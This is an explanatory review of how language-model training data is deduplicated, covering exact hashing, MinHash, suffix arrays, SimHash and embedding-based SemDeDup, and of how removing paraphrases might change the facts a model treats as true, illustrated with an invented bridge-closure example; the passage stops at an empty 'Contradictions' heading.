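# Paraphrase-Level Deduplication of Training Data and Its Effects on Model Beliefs

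## What counts as a duplicate, and what counts as a model's belief?

Deduplication means removing repeated material from a language model's training text, or giving it less weight. Repetition is common in web text. Hundreds of newspapers print the same agency story, shops paste the manufacturer's description under every listing, and crawlers save the same page on several visits. Developers remove repeats to save computing time and to make models less likely to recite particular documents. Their usual tools compare wording, so they find copies and light edits but miss the same claim in new words. Paraphrase-level deduplication would treat the reworded text as a repeat too.

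It is hard to say how paraphrase-level deduplication would affect the claims a model treats as true, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Duplicate" covers several relations between texts, and people use "belief" for several properties of a model that don't always occur together in experiments.

### How one document changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the start of a real passage and predicts the next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions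 of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the actual next token.

The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If a model gives "2014" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.3; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. A document's loss is the average over its tokens. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, write it as ℓ(x; θ), for document x and parameters θ, and define the document's gradient as

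g(x; θ) = ∇θ ℓ(x; θ).

The gradient g(x; θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on document x would rise as that parameter increased. The update from one document is a small step in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η·g(x; θ), where η is the step size. Real training runs average the gradients of many documents before each step, but this doesn't affect the point about copies.

Training reduces the sum of the losses on all the texts in a corpus, so a text that occurs n times is counted n times. Fifty copies of a news story train the model toward the story's exact wording fifty times, though the effect weakens as the model learns to predict the story and has less loss left to reduce. Exact deduplication cuts the fifty terms to one. A paraphrase adds its own term, which trains the model toward different words and perhaps toward the same fact.

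### Seven texts about a bridge

Suppose a local reporter writes one sentence about an invented bridge, and six more texts follow.

| Text | Wording | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The Harrow Bridge closed to traffic on 3 March 2014 after inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. | A reporter saw the barriers go up. |
| Exact copy | The Harrow Bridge closed to traffic on 3 March 2014 after inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. | Another site reposted the original. |
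| Light edit | Harrow Bridge closed to traffic on 3 March 2014 after inspectors found cracks in two piers. | An editor trimmed the original. |
| Paraphrase | The town shut Harrow Bridge to vehicles on 3 March 2014 because an inspection had turned up cracked supports. | Someone reworded the original. |
| Translation | Le pont de Harrow a été fermé à la circulation le 3 mars 2014 après que des inspecteurs ont trouvé des fissures dans deux de ses piles. | Someone translated the original. |
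| Independent report | Harrow Bridge shut to vehicles on 3 March 2014 after engineers saw cracks in its supports. | A second reporter, who never read the original, spoke to the engineers. |
| Contradiction | The Harrow Bridge closed to traffic on 3 March 2016 after inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. | Someone retyped the original and got the year wrong. |

An exact duplicate matches another text character for character or token for token. A near-duplicate, which some papers call a "fuzzy duplicate", shares most of its wording with the original but is not identical, such as a lightly edited copy. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words or another language. Translations are semantic duplicates, and so are paraphrases, which are in the same language as the original.

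One way texts can be related is by sharing the same words. The contradiction shares 18 of its 19 words with the original but denies the one fact a reader would look up. The paraphrase shares only 8 of its 19. If these were full-length articles built the same way, a tool that compares wording would discard the contradiction as a near-copy and keep the paraphrase. Real collections contain cruder cases of texts that share words but not meaning. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) checked 150 pairs of news articles that a text-matching detector had linked. In 27 of the pairs, the articles told different stories and shared only boilerplate, such as a login page or a paywall notice.

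Kazdan and colleagues formally define another relation, having the same meaning. They model a document as a meaning z plus a surface form τ, which covers language, phrasing and formatting; two documents are semantic duplicates if they share z and differ in τ. This definition doesn't depend on where a document came from, so the second reporter's sentence is a semantic duplicate of the original, just as the paraphrase is. They also call two documents "effective duplicates" for a particular model if their gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε for some small ε. A pair of texts can therefore be effective duplicates for one model but not for another. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), even aggressively deduplicated training text retains both paraphrased templates and pages that are redundant in meaning.

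Whether texts count as separate evidence depends on whether they have the same source. Five of the other texts, including the contradiction, derive from the original. The independent report makes the same claim but derives from neither the original nor the original's source. Medicine has long had to deal with this problem, because one clinical trial often produces several publications with different text and partly different content. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link those publications and treat the trial, rather than each publication, as the unit. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models verifying medical claims give too much weight to several papers from one trial.

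### Four things that deduplication might change

Memorization is a model's retention of particular training text. To study it, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a family of models on text into which they had inserted chosen passages between zero and 256 times. Their three measures of memorization are whether the model gives an inserted text unusually low loss, whether it ranks the inserted version above alternatives, and whether it can generate the continuation. One of their tests isolates wording by inserting one of two sentences that mean the same thing and checking which one the model assigns higher probability to. Some measures detect memorization after fewer copies than others. For Wikipedia passages inserted four times, one of their larger models already showed a significant drop in loss, while a test of word-for-word reproduction showed nothing until sixteen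 copies.

Factual recall is producing a fact correctly when the question uses words that did not appear in training. A model can memorize a text without being able to recall its facts in this way. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the rest. When each person had a single biography in a single wording, the models could reproduce the text but scored near zero on the questions. In the bridge example, such a model would complete "The Harrow Bridge closed to traffic on" perfectly but fail on "When did they shut the bridge at Harrow?" Models can also recall facts without having memorized a string. Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of biographies, and those models could supply personal details in response to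 queries they had never seen.

Some researchers deny that a language model can really know or believe anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains. They consider it an open empirical question whether any given model does so too. They propose that a belief-like internal state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model should use it to produce its output.

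A looser working definition is enough for studying deduplication. A model believes a claim if it consistently asserts the claim, or gives it higher probability than competing claims, across different wordings and in tasks that depend on it. A model that believes the 2014 date should give that date however the question is worded, and should also route a lorry another way in a story set in 2015.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turn this sort of definition into tests. They give a model a false fact, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and look for three signs:

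- the model uses the fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- it holds to the fact when another model argues against it over several turns;
- its internal activity for the false statement resembles its activity for true ones.

Models can pass some of these tests and fail others. When the researchers put the false fact only in the prompt, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. A model trained on documents describing an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. If the researchers had asked only a single direct question, they would have recorded a belief in both cases.

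There is decent evidence that the concept earns its keep. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about the same 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments), using 16 differently framed prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a model in which one hidden number z, the degree of belief, drives every answer. For a yes-or-no decision j,

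logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and the two constants belong to the prompt. For the most capable models, an estimate of z from some answers predicted the held-out answers well, ranking 80 to 95% of comparable pairs correctly. Weaker models were much less coherent. All of these cases put the relevant information in the prompt, though, so the result supports belief as a way of describing answers and leaves open how training text produces one.

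Beliefs of equal strength can also differ in stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use a model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigns to a claim, both alone and given each of the other statements it does not reject. They define the claim's stability as the share of those statements that leave its probability above the model's threshold for belief. Across 12 models, the strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83% of model-subject combinations. A model trained on both the original and the contradiction might strongly favour 2014 and still be easily persuaded to drop it, if it also treats 2016 as plausible.

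The fourth thing is the model's estimate of how many people hold a view. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would agree. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" and correctly predicted that most people would accept it. The two answers differed in this way about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms, so an experimenter testing ordinary factual claims could easily mistake a change in one answer for a change in the other.

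Numerical estimates allow a finer comparison with surveys. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how willing people in each of 125 countries think their compatriots are to pay toward climate action. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed the survey figure by 7.6 percentage points on average. Its error fell to about 5.4 points when the prompt included people's actual willingness to pay. The name-only prompt is better suited to testing deduplication, because facts in the prompt can hide whatever impression the training text left.

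### Why copies and witnesses are hard to tell apart

An independent report adds evidence that a reworded copy does not. Suppose a reporter on the scene is four times as likely to write "2014" if the bridge closed that year as if it didn't. A careful reader who starts at even odds would move to 4 to 1 after reading the original. The exact copy, the light edit, the paraphrase and the translation add nothing, because their writers would have passed on the date whether or not it was right. The second reporter multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1. A reader who mistook all six texts for independent reports would arrive at 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. A reader who dismissed the second reporter's sentence as another paraphrase would wrongly stay at 4 to 1.

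Language models make the overcounting error when they weigh reports in a prompt. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reports under different outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three identical ones, which is not a significant difference, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that most models discount exact repetition. So the stronger models seem to detect copying when the words match, and rewording may be enough to prevent this. These results are about reading prompts and don't settle what happens in training. But the pretraining loss doesn't account for a document's source unless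 the text names it.

The text alone is often not enough to tell a paraphrase from an independent report. In the bridge example, the independent report shares more words with the original (11 of its 16) than the paraphrase does (8 of its 19). Metales and colleagues had the same problem with real news. They chose 250 pairs of differently worded articles that were likely to describe the same event, and two of them separately labelled each pair as independent, same-source, about different events, or unclear. On 47 of the pairs, they either disagreed or agreed that they couldn't tell. Developers who deduplicate by meaning would have to make that judgement across billions of documents, mostly without any record of who copied whom.

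## How are exact copies and near-copies found?

Comparing every document with every other would take far too long. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports starting deduplication with 38.7 billion web pages, which make about 7.5 × 10²⁰ pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 24,000 years. So every practical method replaces pairwise comparison with sorting or lookup. Usually the program computes a short code from each text, so that duplicates get the same or nearly the same code, and then groups texts by code.

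### Hashing documents and paragraphs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Olmo 3's developers computed a 128-bit hash of each page's text and kept one page per hash value. There are 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the chance that some two different pages among the 38.7 billion share a value is about 2 in 10¹⁸.

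False matches are therefore not a concern, but one extra comma is enough to hide a copy. Many pipelines reduce this problem by standardizing the text before they hash it. CCNet, an early pipeline for web text, makes everything lowercase and strips special characters, as *LSHBloom* (2024) describes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, go further and replace dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders, so that pages generated from one template will match. In the bridge example, this would give the original and the contradiction the same hash, because they differ only in the year. Wang and colleagues leave numbers in computer code unchanged because a different constant may matter there, but a different number may also matter in a news story.

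Hashing whole pages also misses a paragraph that two otherwise different pages share. Many pipelines therefore hash lines or paragraphs as well, which produces far more hashes than documents. A Bloom filter keeps track of them in little memory. It consists of m bits, all 0 at the start, and k hash functions that each map a paragraph to one position among the bits. For each new paragraph, the program checks the k positions:

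- If any of them holds a 0, the paragraph is new, and the program sets all k positions to 1.
- If all of them hold a 1, the program treats the paragraph as a repeat and discards it.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact repeat, but it sometimes discards a new paragraph because earlier paragraphs happened to fill all its positions. After n paragraphs, a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−kn/m), so the rate of false positives is roughly

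(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

The developers of the open model K2-V2 used a filter with a capacity of a billion entries and a false-positive rate of 0.001 (*K2-V2*, 2025). By the formula, ten hash functions and about 14.4 bits per entry would achieve this. The whole filter would take up 1.8 gigabytes, however long the documents were.

Dolma, the corpus used to train earlier Olmo models, was filtered with Bloom filters to remove repeated paragraphs. One variant looks up each paragraph's n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of n words or tokens, instead of the whole paragraph. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, notes that such filters compare a document with the whole corpus rather than with one other document. In the bridge texts, for example, the second reporter's sentence contains 12 five-word sequences. One ("on 3 March 2014 after") also occurs in the original, and two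 others occur in the paraphrase. If the filter already held the other six texts, it would count a quarter of this independent report as repeated text, even though none of those six contains more than two of the sequences.

### Suffix arrays

Hashing a paragraph finds a repeat only if the repeated text starts and ends where the paragraph does. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built a tool that finds repeated passages wherever they start. It joins the whole corpus into one long string and sorts all the string's suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", for example, sort as follows:

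| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The column of positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3) is the suffix array. The program stores only these numbers, at 8 bytes per token of text. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so the program can find every repeated passage above a chosen length by comparing neighbours in one pass down the list.

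Lee and colleagues set the minimum length for a substring match at 50 tokens. In C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents whose makers had already removed some repeated text, they found one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small Chinese and English model, describes a drop-down menu of months that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open corpora start, and that only substring matching could identify.

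The 50-token minimum reflects an argument by Lee and colleagues that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote the same source. A long match is therefore good evidence of a common origin, though a paraphrase derives from its source without sharing any long passage with it. Short matches are poor evidence because stock phrases and titles recur in unrelated texts. But the minimum also makes the tool ignore short documents. In one corpus of single news sentences, Lee and colleagues found that 90% of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens, so the tool could not have matched them even if they were identical. The bridge sentences are also too short for it to match.

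Building a suffix array for an entire web corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so pipelines commonly divide the corpus into shards and process each one separately. Wang and colleagues stress that the program therefore never compares copies in different shards. Olmo 3's developers used 56 shards for this step. If documents go to shards at random, two copies of a passage have only a 1 in 56 chance of landing in the same shard.

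### MinHash

None of these methods deals well with a document that someone has lightly edited throughout. For that, most developers use MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997. It begins by cutting each text into overlapping sequences, often of five words, and treating the text as the set of those sequences. The original bridge sentence has 19 words and so 15 sequences: "the Harrow Bridge closed to", "Harrow Bridge closed to traffic", and so on. The Jaccard similarity of two texts with sets A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

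s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The light edit has 12 sequences, of which 11 also occur in the original. Together the two texts have 15 + 12 − 11 = 16 different sequences, so s = 11/16, or about 0.69.

MinHash estimates s without comparing the sets. The program applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest value, the minimum hash. A good hash function in effect puts all possible sequences in random order, so each of the 16 different sequences in the original and the light edit is equally likely to come first among them. If one of the 11 shared sequences comes first, it supplies the minimum for both texts, and their minimum hashes agree. Otherwise, the first sequence is in only one of the texts, and the minimum hashes differ. The chance of agreement is therefore 11/16, which is s. The same argument works for any two sets.

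One agreement or disagreement gives little information, so developers repeat the procedure with many hash functions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 112 for FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token web corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The share of the 112 minima on which two documents agree estimates s with a standard error of about 0.04.

That would still leave all the pairs to check. Developers avoid this by dividing each document's minima into b bands of r hashes each and sorting documents by band. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r hashes agree in at least one band. The probability follows in four steps:

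1. The chance that the two documents agree on one hash is s.
2. The chance that they agree on all r hashes in a given band is s^r, so the chance that they don't is 1 − s^r.
3. The chance that they fail to match in every one of the b bands is (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The chance that they match in at least one band is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8 hashes each. For a pair with s = 0.75, the chance of matching in a given band is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance of matching in none of the 14 bands is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of detection. At s = 0.3, the chance of matching in a given band is 0.3⁸, or about 0.000066, and the chance of detection is about 0.1%.

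The two settings move this curve. More hashes per band make a chance match less likely, and more bands give similar documents more opportunities to match. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), on a mathematics corpus from NVIDIA, reports 20 bands of 13. RefinedWeb, an older web corpus, used 450 bands of 20, which Penedo and colleagues decided against because 9,000 hashes per document cost far more to compute and store. The formula gives these chances of detection:

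| Corpus | Bands × hashes per band | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Olmo 3's web data | 26 × 11 | 1.3% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 20 × 13 | 0.2% | 18% | 68% | 99.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 450 × 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because s depends on the unit and length of the sequences. Olmo 3's developers used sequences of five tokens rather than five words, and NVIDIA's used sequences of 24 characters.

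A little rewording is enough to get below these thresholds. Replacing one word in the middle of a text removes all five of the five-word sequences that contain it and adds five new ones. If the replacements are at least five words apart, replacing one word in every 35 lowers s to about 0.75, and replacing one in 15 lowers it to 0.5, where FineWeb's settings find only 5% of pairs. A 500-word article would need about 33 replacements to reach 0.5, which is much less work than paraphrasing it.

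Pipelines differ in what they do with a candidate pair. Penedo and colleagues treated every candidate pair as duplicates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes using the same 14 bands of 8 hashes on a multilingual dataset, then rejecting candidate pairs whose estimated similarity is 0.8 or less. Olmo 3's developers computed the actual Jaccard similarity within all but the largest groups, using three-token sequences.

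Most pipelines then merge pairs that share a document into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. The light edit and the contradiction share 6 of 21 sequences (s = 0.29), so FineWeb's settings would almost never match them directly. But if each happened to match the original, all three would form a cluster. FineWeb keeps a random document from each cluster, and Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled one. Either rule could keep only the document with the wrong year.

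### SimHash

SimHash also gives similar texts similar codes. The program hashes every word or sequence in a text to, say, 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, it adds 1 for every hash that has a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every hash that has a 0. The text's code has a 1 wherever the total is above zero and a 0 everywhere else. A small edit changes only a few of the hashes, so it flips few bits in the code. The program therefore looks for codes that differ in only a few positions.

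If each text is a vector with a 1 for every sequence it contains, the chance that a given SimHash bit differs between two texts is approximately θ/π, where θ is the angle between their vectors. For unrelated texts the angle is 90 degrees, so about 32 of the 64 bits differ. SimHash is much less common than MinHash in publicly described pipelines, though Penedo and colleagues report that it was used for ROOTS, another open corpus.

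### The bridge texts again

Here is how each of the other texts compares with the original. The last three columns use five-word sequences, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Text | Same hash? | Longest shared run | s | Chance of detection (FineWeb settings) | Expected SimHash difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | 19 words | 15/15 = 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| Light edit | No | 15 words | 11/16 = 0.69 | 51% | 12 bits |
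| Contradiction | No | 9 words | 10/20 = 0.50 | 5% | 17 bits |
| Independent report | No | 5 words | 1/26 = 0.04 | Under 1 in 10 billion | 30 bits |
| Paraphrase | No | 4 words | 0/30 = 0 | 0 | 32 bits |
| Translation | No | 1 word | 0 | 0 | 32 bits |

A hash of the whole text and a Bloom filter of whole paragraphs both catch only the exact copy. A suffix array with the usual 50-token minimum catches nothing here because these texts are too short. In passages of a few hundred words, it would find the exact copy and any long stretch left unedited. MinHash finds the exact copy and has an even chance of finding the light edit. SimHash with a limit of a few bits would find only the exact copy.

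None of the methods detects the paraphrase. The longest run of words it shares with the original is "on 3 March 2014", which is one word too short to count. As with single words, the independent report is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, so no threshold on s could remove the paraphrase and keep the independent report. The paraphrase and the independent report are closer to each other (s = 2/25, or 0.08) than either is to the original.

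These methods mostly miss the contradiction too, but only because the texts are so short. If the original were a 500-word article and the other version differed only in the year, they would share 491 of 501 sequences, so s would be 0.98. FineWeb's settings would almost certainly match them, and the two versions' SimHash codes would differ by about three bits. A single wrong fact affects all of these measures less as the article gets longer.

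### What open pipelines use, and how much they remove

MinHash is the usual method for finding near-duplicates. *LSHBloom* reports that MinHash was used for models including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's Llama 3, and for open corpora including the Pile, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. MinHash was the only deduplication method in FineWeb's final recipe. Running it separately on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

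Olmo 3's developers combined three deduplication methods to make the web portion of their corpus, Dolma 3. They started with 104 crawls and deduplicated the text after filtering out spam, other low-quality text and non-English pages.

| Step | Web documents left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 billion | |
| Hashing whole documents | 12.8 billion | 67% of documents |
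| MinHash | 9.8 billion | 23% of documents |
| Suffix arrays, passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text, by bytes |

MinHash would also have found the exact copies, but the developers ran the hashing step first because it takes much less computation. This left a third of the documents for MinHash to process. They also changed how the suffix-array step deletes text. If repeated passages lie at both ends of a stretch and cover at least 80% of it, the program removes the entire stretch to avoid leaving isolated fragments.

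The 23% probably undercounts the near-duplicates, because the developers ran MinHash separately on 32 shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, a near-duplicate pair has only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard, so most pairs remain. Thousands of lightly edited versions of a story would be reduced to about 32, one per shard. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes the alternative, a single MinHash pass over tens of billions of documents. K2-V2's developers also removed near-duplicates globally, across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and their curated sources, after exact matching had removed about 17% and left 40.2 billion documents.

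*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes the most recent of the large pipelines. It started with even more text, a collection of 245 billion web pages. Exact matching by hash left 97 billion documents. The developers then sorted these by subject and removed near-duplicates within each group. Excluding non-English pages, this second step cut 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, a drop of 52.6%. The loss was 36% for mathematics pages and 53% for general English pages.

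Such percentages are hard to compare, because each pipeline starts from a different pool and filters it at a different stage. The same settings can also give very different results on different collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes a set of Armenian models and datasets, reports that 14 bands of 8 hashes on five-word sequences removed 22.4% of an Armenian corpus but 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. The developers attribute the difference to Armenian news sites, which repeat a lot of each other's text. A different program, using 30-character sequences instead of five-word ones, removed a similar share of the Armenian corpus, 23.5%.

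A good deal of repetition survives even thorough deduplication. Wang and colleagues ran MinHash across an entire web corpus, then split the remaining documents into lines and, separately, into sentences, replaced the numbers with placeholders, and counted how often each line and sentence occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54% of the text, and sentences that occurred only once made up 43%. The rest appeared at least twice, much of it in documents different enough overall for MinHash to keep. The most frequent repeats were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted passages.

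MinHash can miss copies of the same work when their spelling differs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, where MinHash removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. Most of these were repeated scans of the same book or newspaper issue. The corpus also has works in two editions, a clean transcription and a machine-read scan in the old spelling. A reader would recognise them as the same book at once, but they share too few five-word sequences for MinHash to match them.

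## How are paraphrases found, and what does the method get wrong?

The bridge paraphrase shares no five-word sequence with the original, so a program can match the two only by comparing what they mean. Developers do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text, and the network's training puts texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

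cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the best-known method for removing documents this way. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every document. For text, they ran each document through a small language model and took the model's internal state at the last token.
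2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and treat pairs at 1 − ε or above as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the document least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

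Clustering makes the method practical. For n documents in k clusters of roughly equal size, the number of comparisons grows as n²/k rather than n². Abbas and colleagues did most of their experiments on a set of 440 million captioned images, where using 50,000 clusters cut the comparisons from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹².

The program compares texts only within the same cluster, so it misses paraphrases that fall into different clusters, however similar they are. Using fewer, larger clusters makes these misses rarer but requires more computation. Abbas and colleagues found that going from 10,000 clusters to 70,000 hardly changed the accuracy of the image models they trained, but accuracy is a poor measure of how many paraphrases of one claim remain in the data.

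They also chose the threshold, ε, to keep a target amount of data, so it has little to do with meaning. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolated to hit the target. In their experiments, a pair counts as duplicates roughly when it is among the most similar pairs, with the cutoff set by how much data they wanted to remove.

To train a model for manufacturing text, Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, selected about 21 million relevant documents from FineWeb. After a MinHash pass, they split each document into chunks of 512 tokens, embedded the chunks, and averaged the embeddings for each document. They grouped the documents into 1,000 clusters and deleted any document within a distance of 0.15 of another, which is a cosine similarity of 0.85 if distance means one minus the cosine, as it does in SemDeDup. MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80%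 of the documents. Training took a third less time, and the model did about as well as one trained on the full set (82.6 against 82.5 on average at picking out technical terms).

### What the early experiments measured

For text, Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on C4, a partly deduplicated dataset. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Models with 125 million parameters did as well when trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept as when trained on the 96% that a word-matching method kept. Models trained for more than one pass over a smaller set could match the perplexity of a single pass over the full dataset with 10 to 15% less computation.

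*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea at a larger scale. It runs SemDeDup, keeps 75% of the documents, clusters those again, and deletes the ones nearest the cluster centres, which are the most typical. The second clustering matters because machine-made pages, such as advertisements for Nike shoes built from one template, form dense groups that take up whole clusters. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens chosen this way, needed 20% fewer updates to match the perplexity of a model trained on randomly chosen documents, and was 2% more accurate on average across 16 language tasks.

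However, D4 always made models worse at predicting ordinary web pages held out of training. Many of those pages lay in the crowded regions that the method thins out.

A later comparison was less favourable to SemDeDup. *DataComp-LM* compares several filters on models with about a billion parameters, scored over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy. The model scored 27.1 with SemDeDup, 27.5 without it, and 30.2 with a simple quality classifier. All of these experiments measured efficiency or general ability, not whether a model's belief about a particular claim changed.

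### Which large pipelines use embeddings

Most published pipelines still detect duplicates only by wording. The descriptions of *Olmo 3*, *K2-V2* and Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam cover hashing and near-duplicate matching but no embedding step. Developers of the leading closed models publish too little about their data for outsiders to tell whether they use one.

The clearest exception is GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model that Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained on 23 trillion tokens. Its developers sorted web pages by quality and trained the model on the best ones more than three times each. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that many of these high-scoring pages were near-identical and generated from templates. MinHash couldn't remove them, so the developers added SemDeDup. The successor model's web data builds on the same pipeline (*GLM-5*, 2026).

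Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CuraWeb* an English web corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan. MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and an embedding pass then removed 19% of those, leaving 6.42 billion. Models trained on a version made without the embedding pass scored lower on benchmarks.

At least one frontier-scale developer has removed documents based on their meaning, but did so to target template pages. It is unknown whether the same pass also removed many true paraphrases.

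Computing time probably isn't the main obstacle. Tirumala and colleagues needed about 888 processor-hours on A100 graphics processors to embed 400 billion tokens with a 125-million-parameter model, and the faster training saved about 4,300. At that rate, embedding the 52.7 trillion tokens that Reflection had left after near-duplicate removal would take about 117,000 processor-hours, or five days on a thousand processors. For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the company's reinforcement learning run used 10,500 newer processors for four weeks, which is about 7 million processor-hours.

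### Same template, different facts

The pages that embedding methods remove most readily are often pages that share a template but contain different facts, rather than paraphrases. Li and colleagues found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, including tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for each state. They call these pages semantically equivalent, which is reasonable if the goal is to teach a model the format of a tax page, but each state's tax rate is a separate fact that is lost when its page is deleted. Abbas and colleagues also found that their strictest thresholds mostly caught templated text in which a name or a place had changed.

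Li and colleagues also measured how often a high similarity score is wrong. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of documents at each level of similarity and counted the false matches:

| Cosine similarity | False matches | False matches with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
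| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

These rates depend on which pairs GPT-4o counted as the same, and MinHash had already removed the easy cases. Even so, the rates are high. A pair scoring just above 0.95, a common cutoff, was more likely to be a false match than a true one.

The last column shows their remedy, which is to require more than one match before deleting a document. Each match adds points, from 2 at the bottom of the range to 8 at the top, and the program deletes a document only if its total exceeds 10. As a side effect, two paraphrases that match only each other are both kept, because one match is worth at most 8 points. But when many outlets report a story in similar language, their articles collect enough points to be deleted, whether or not the outlets copied one another.

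### Contradictions

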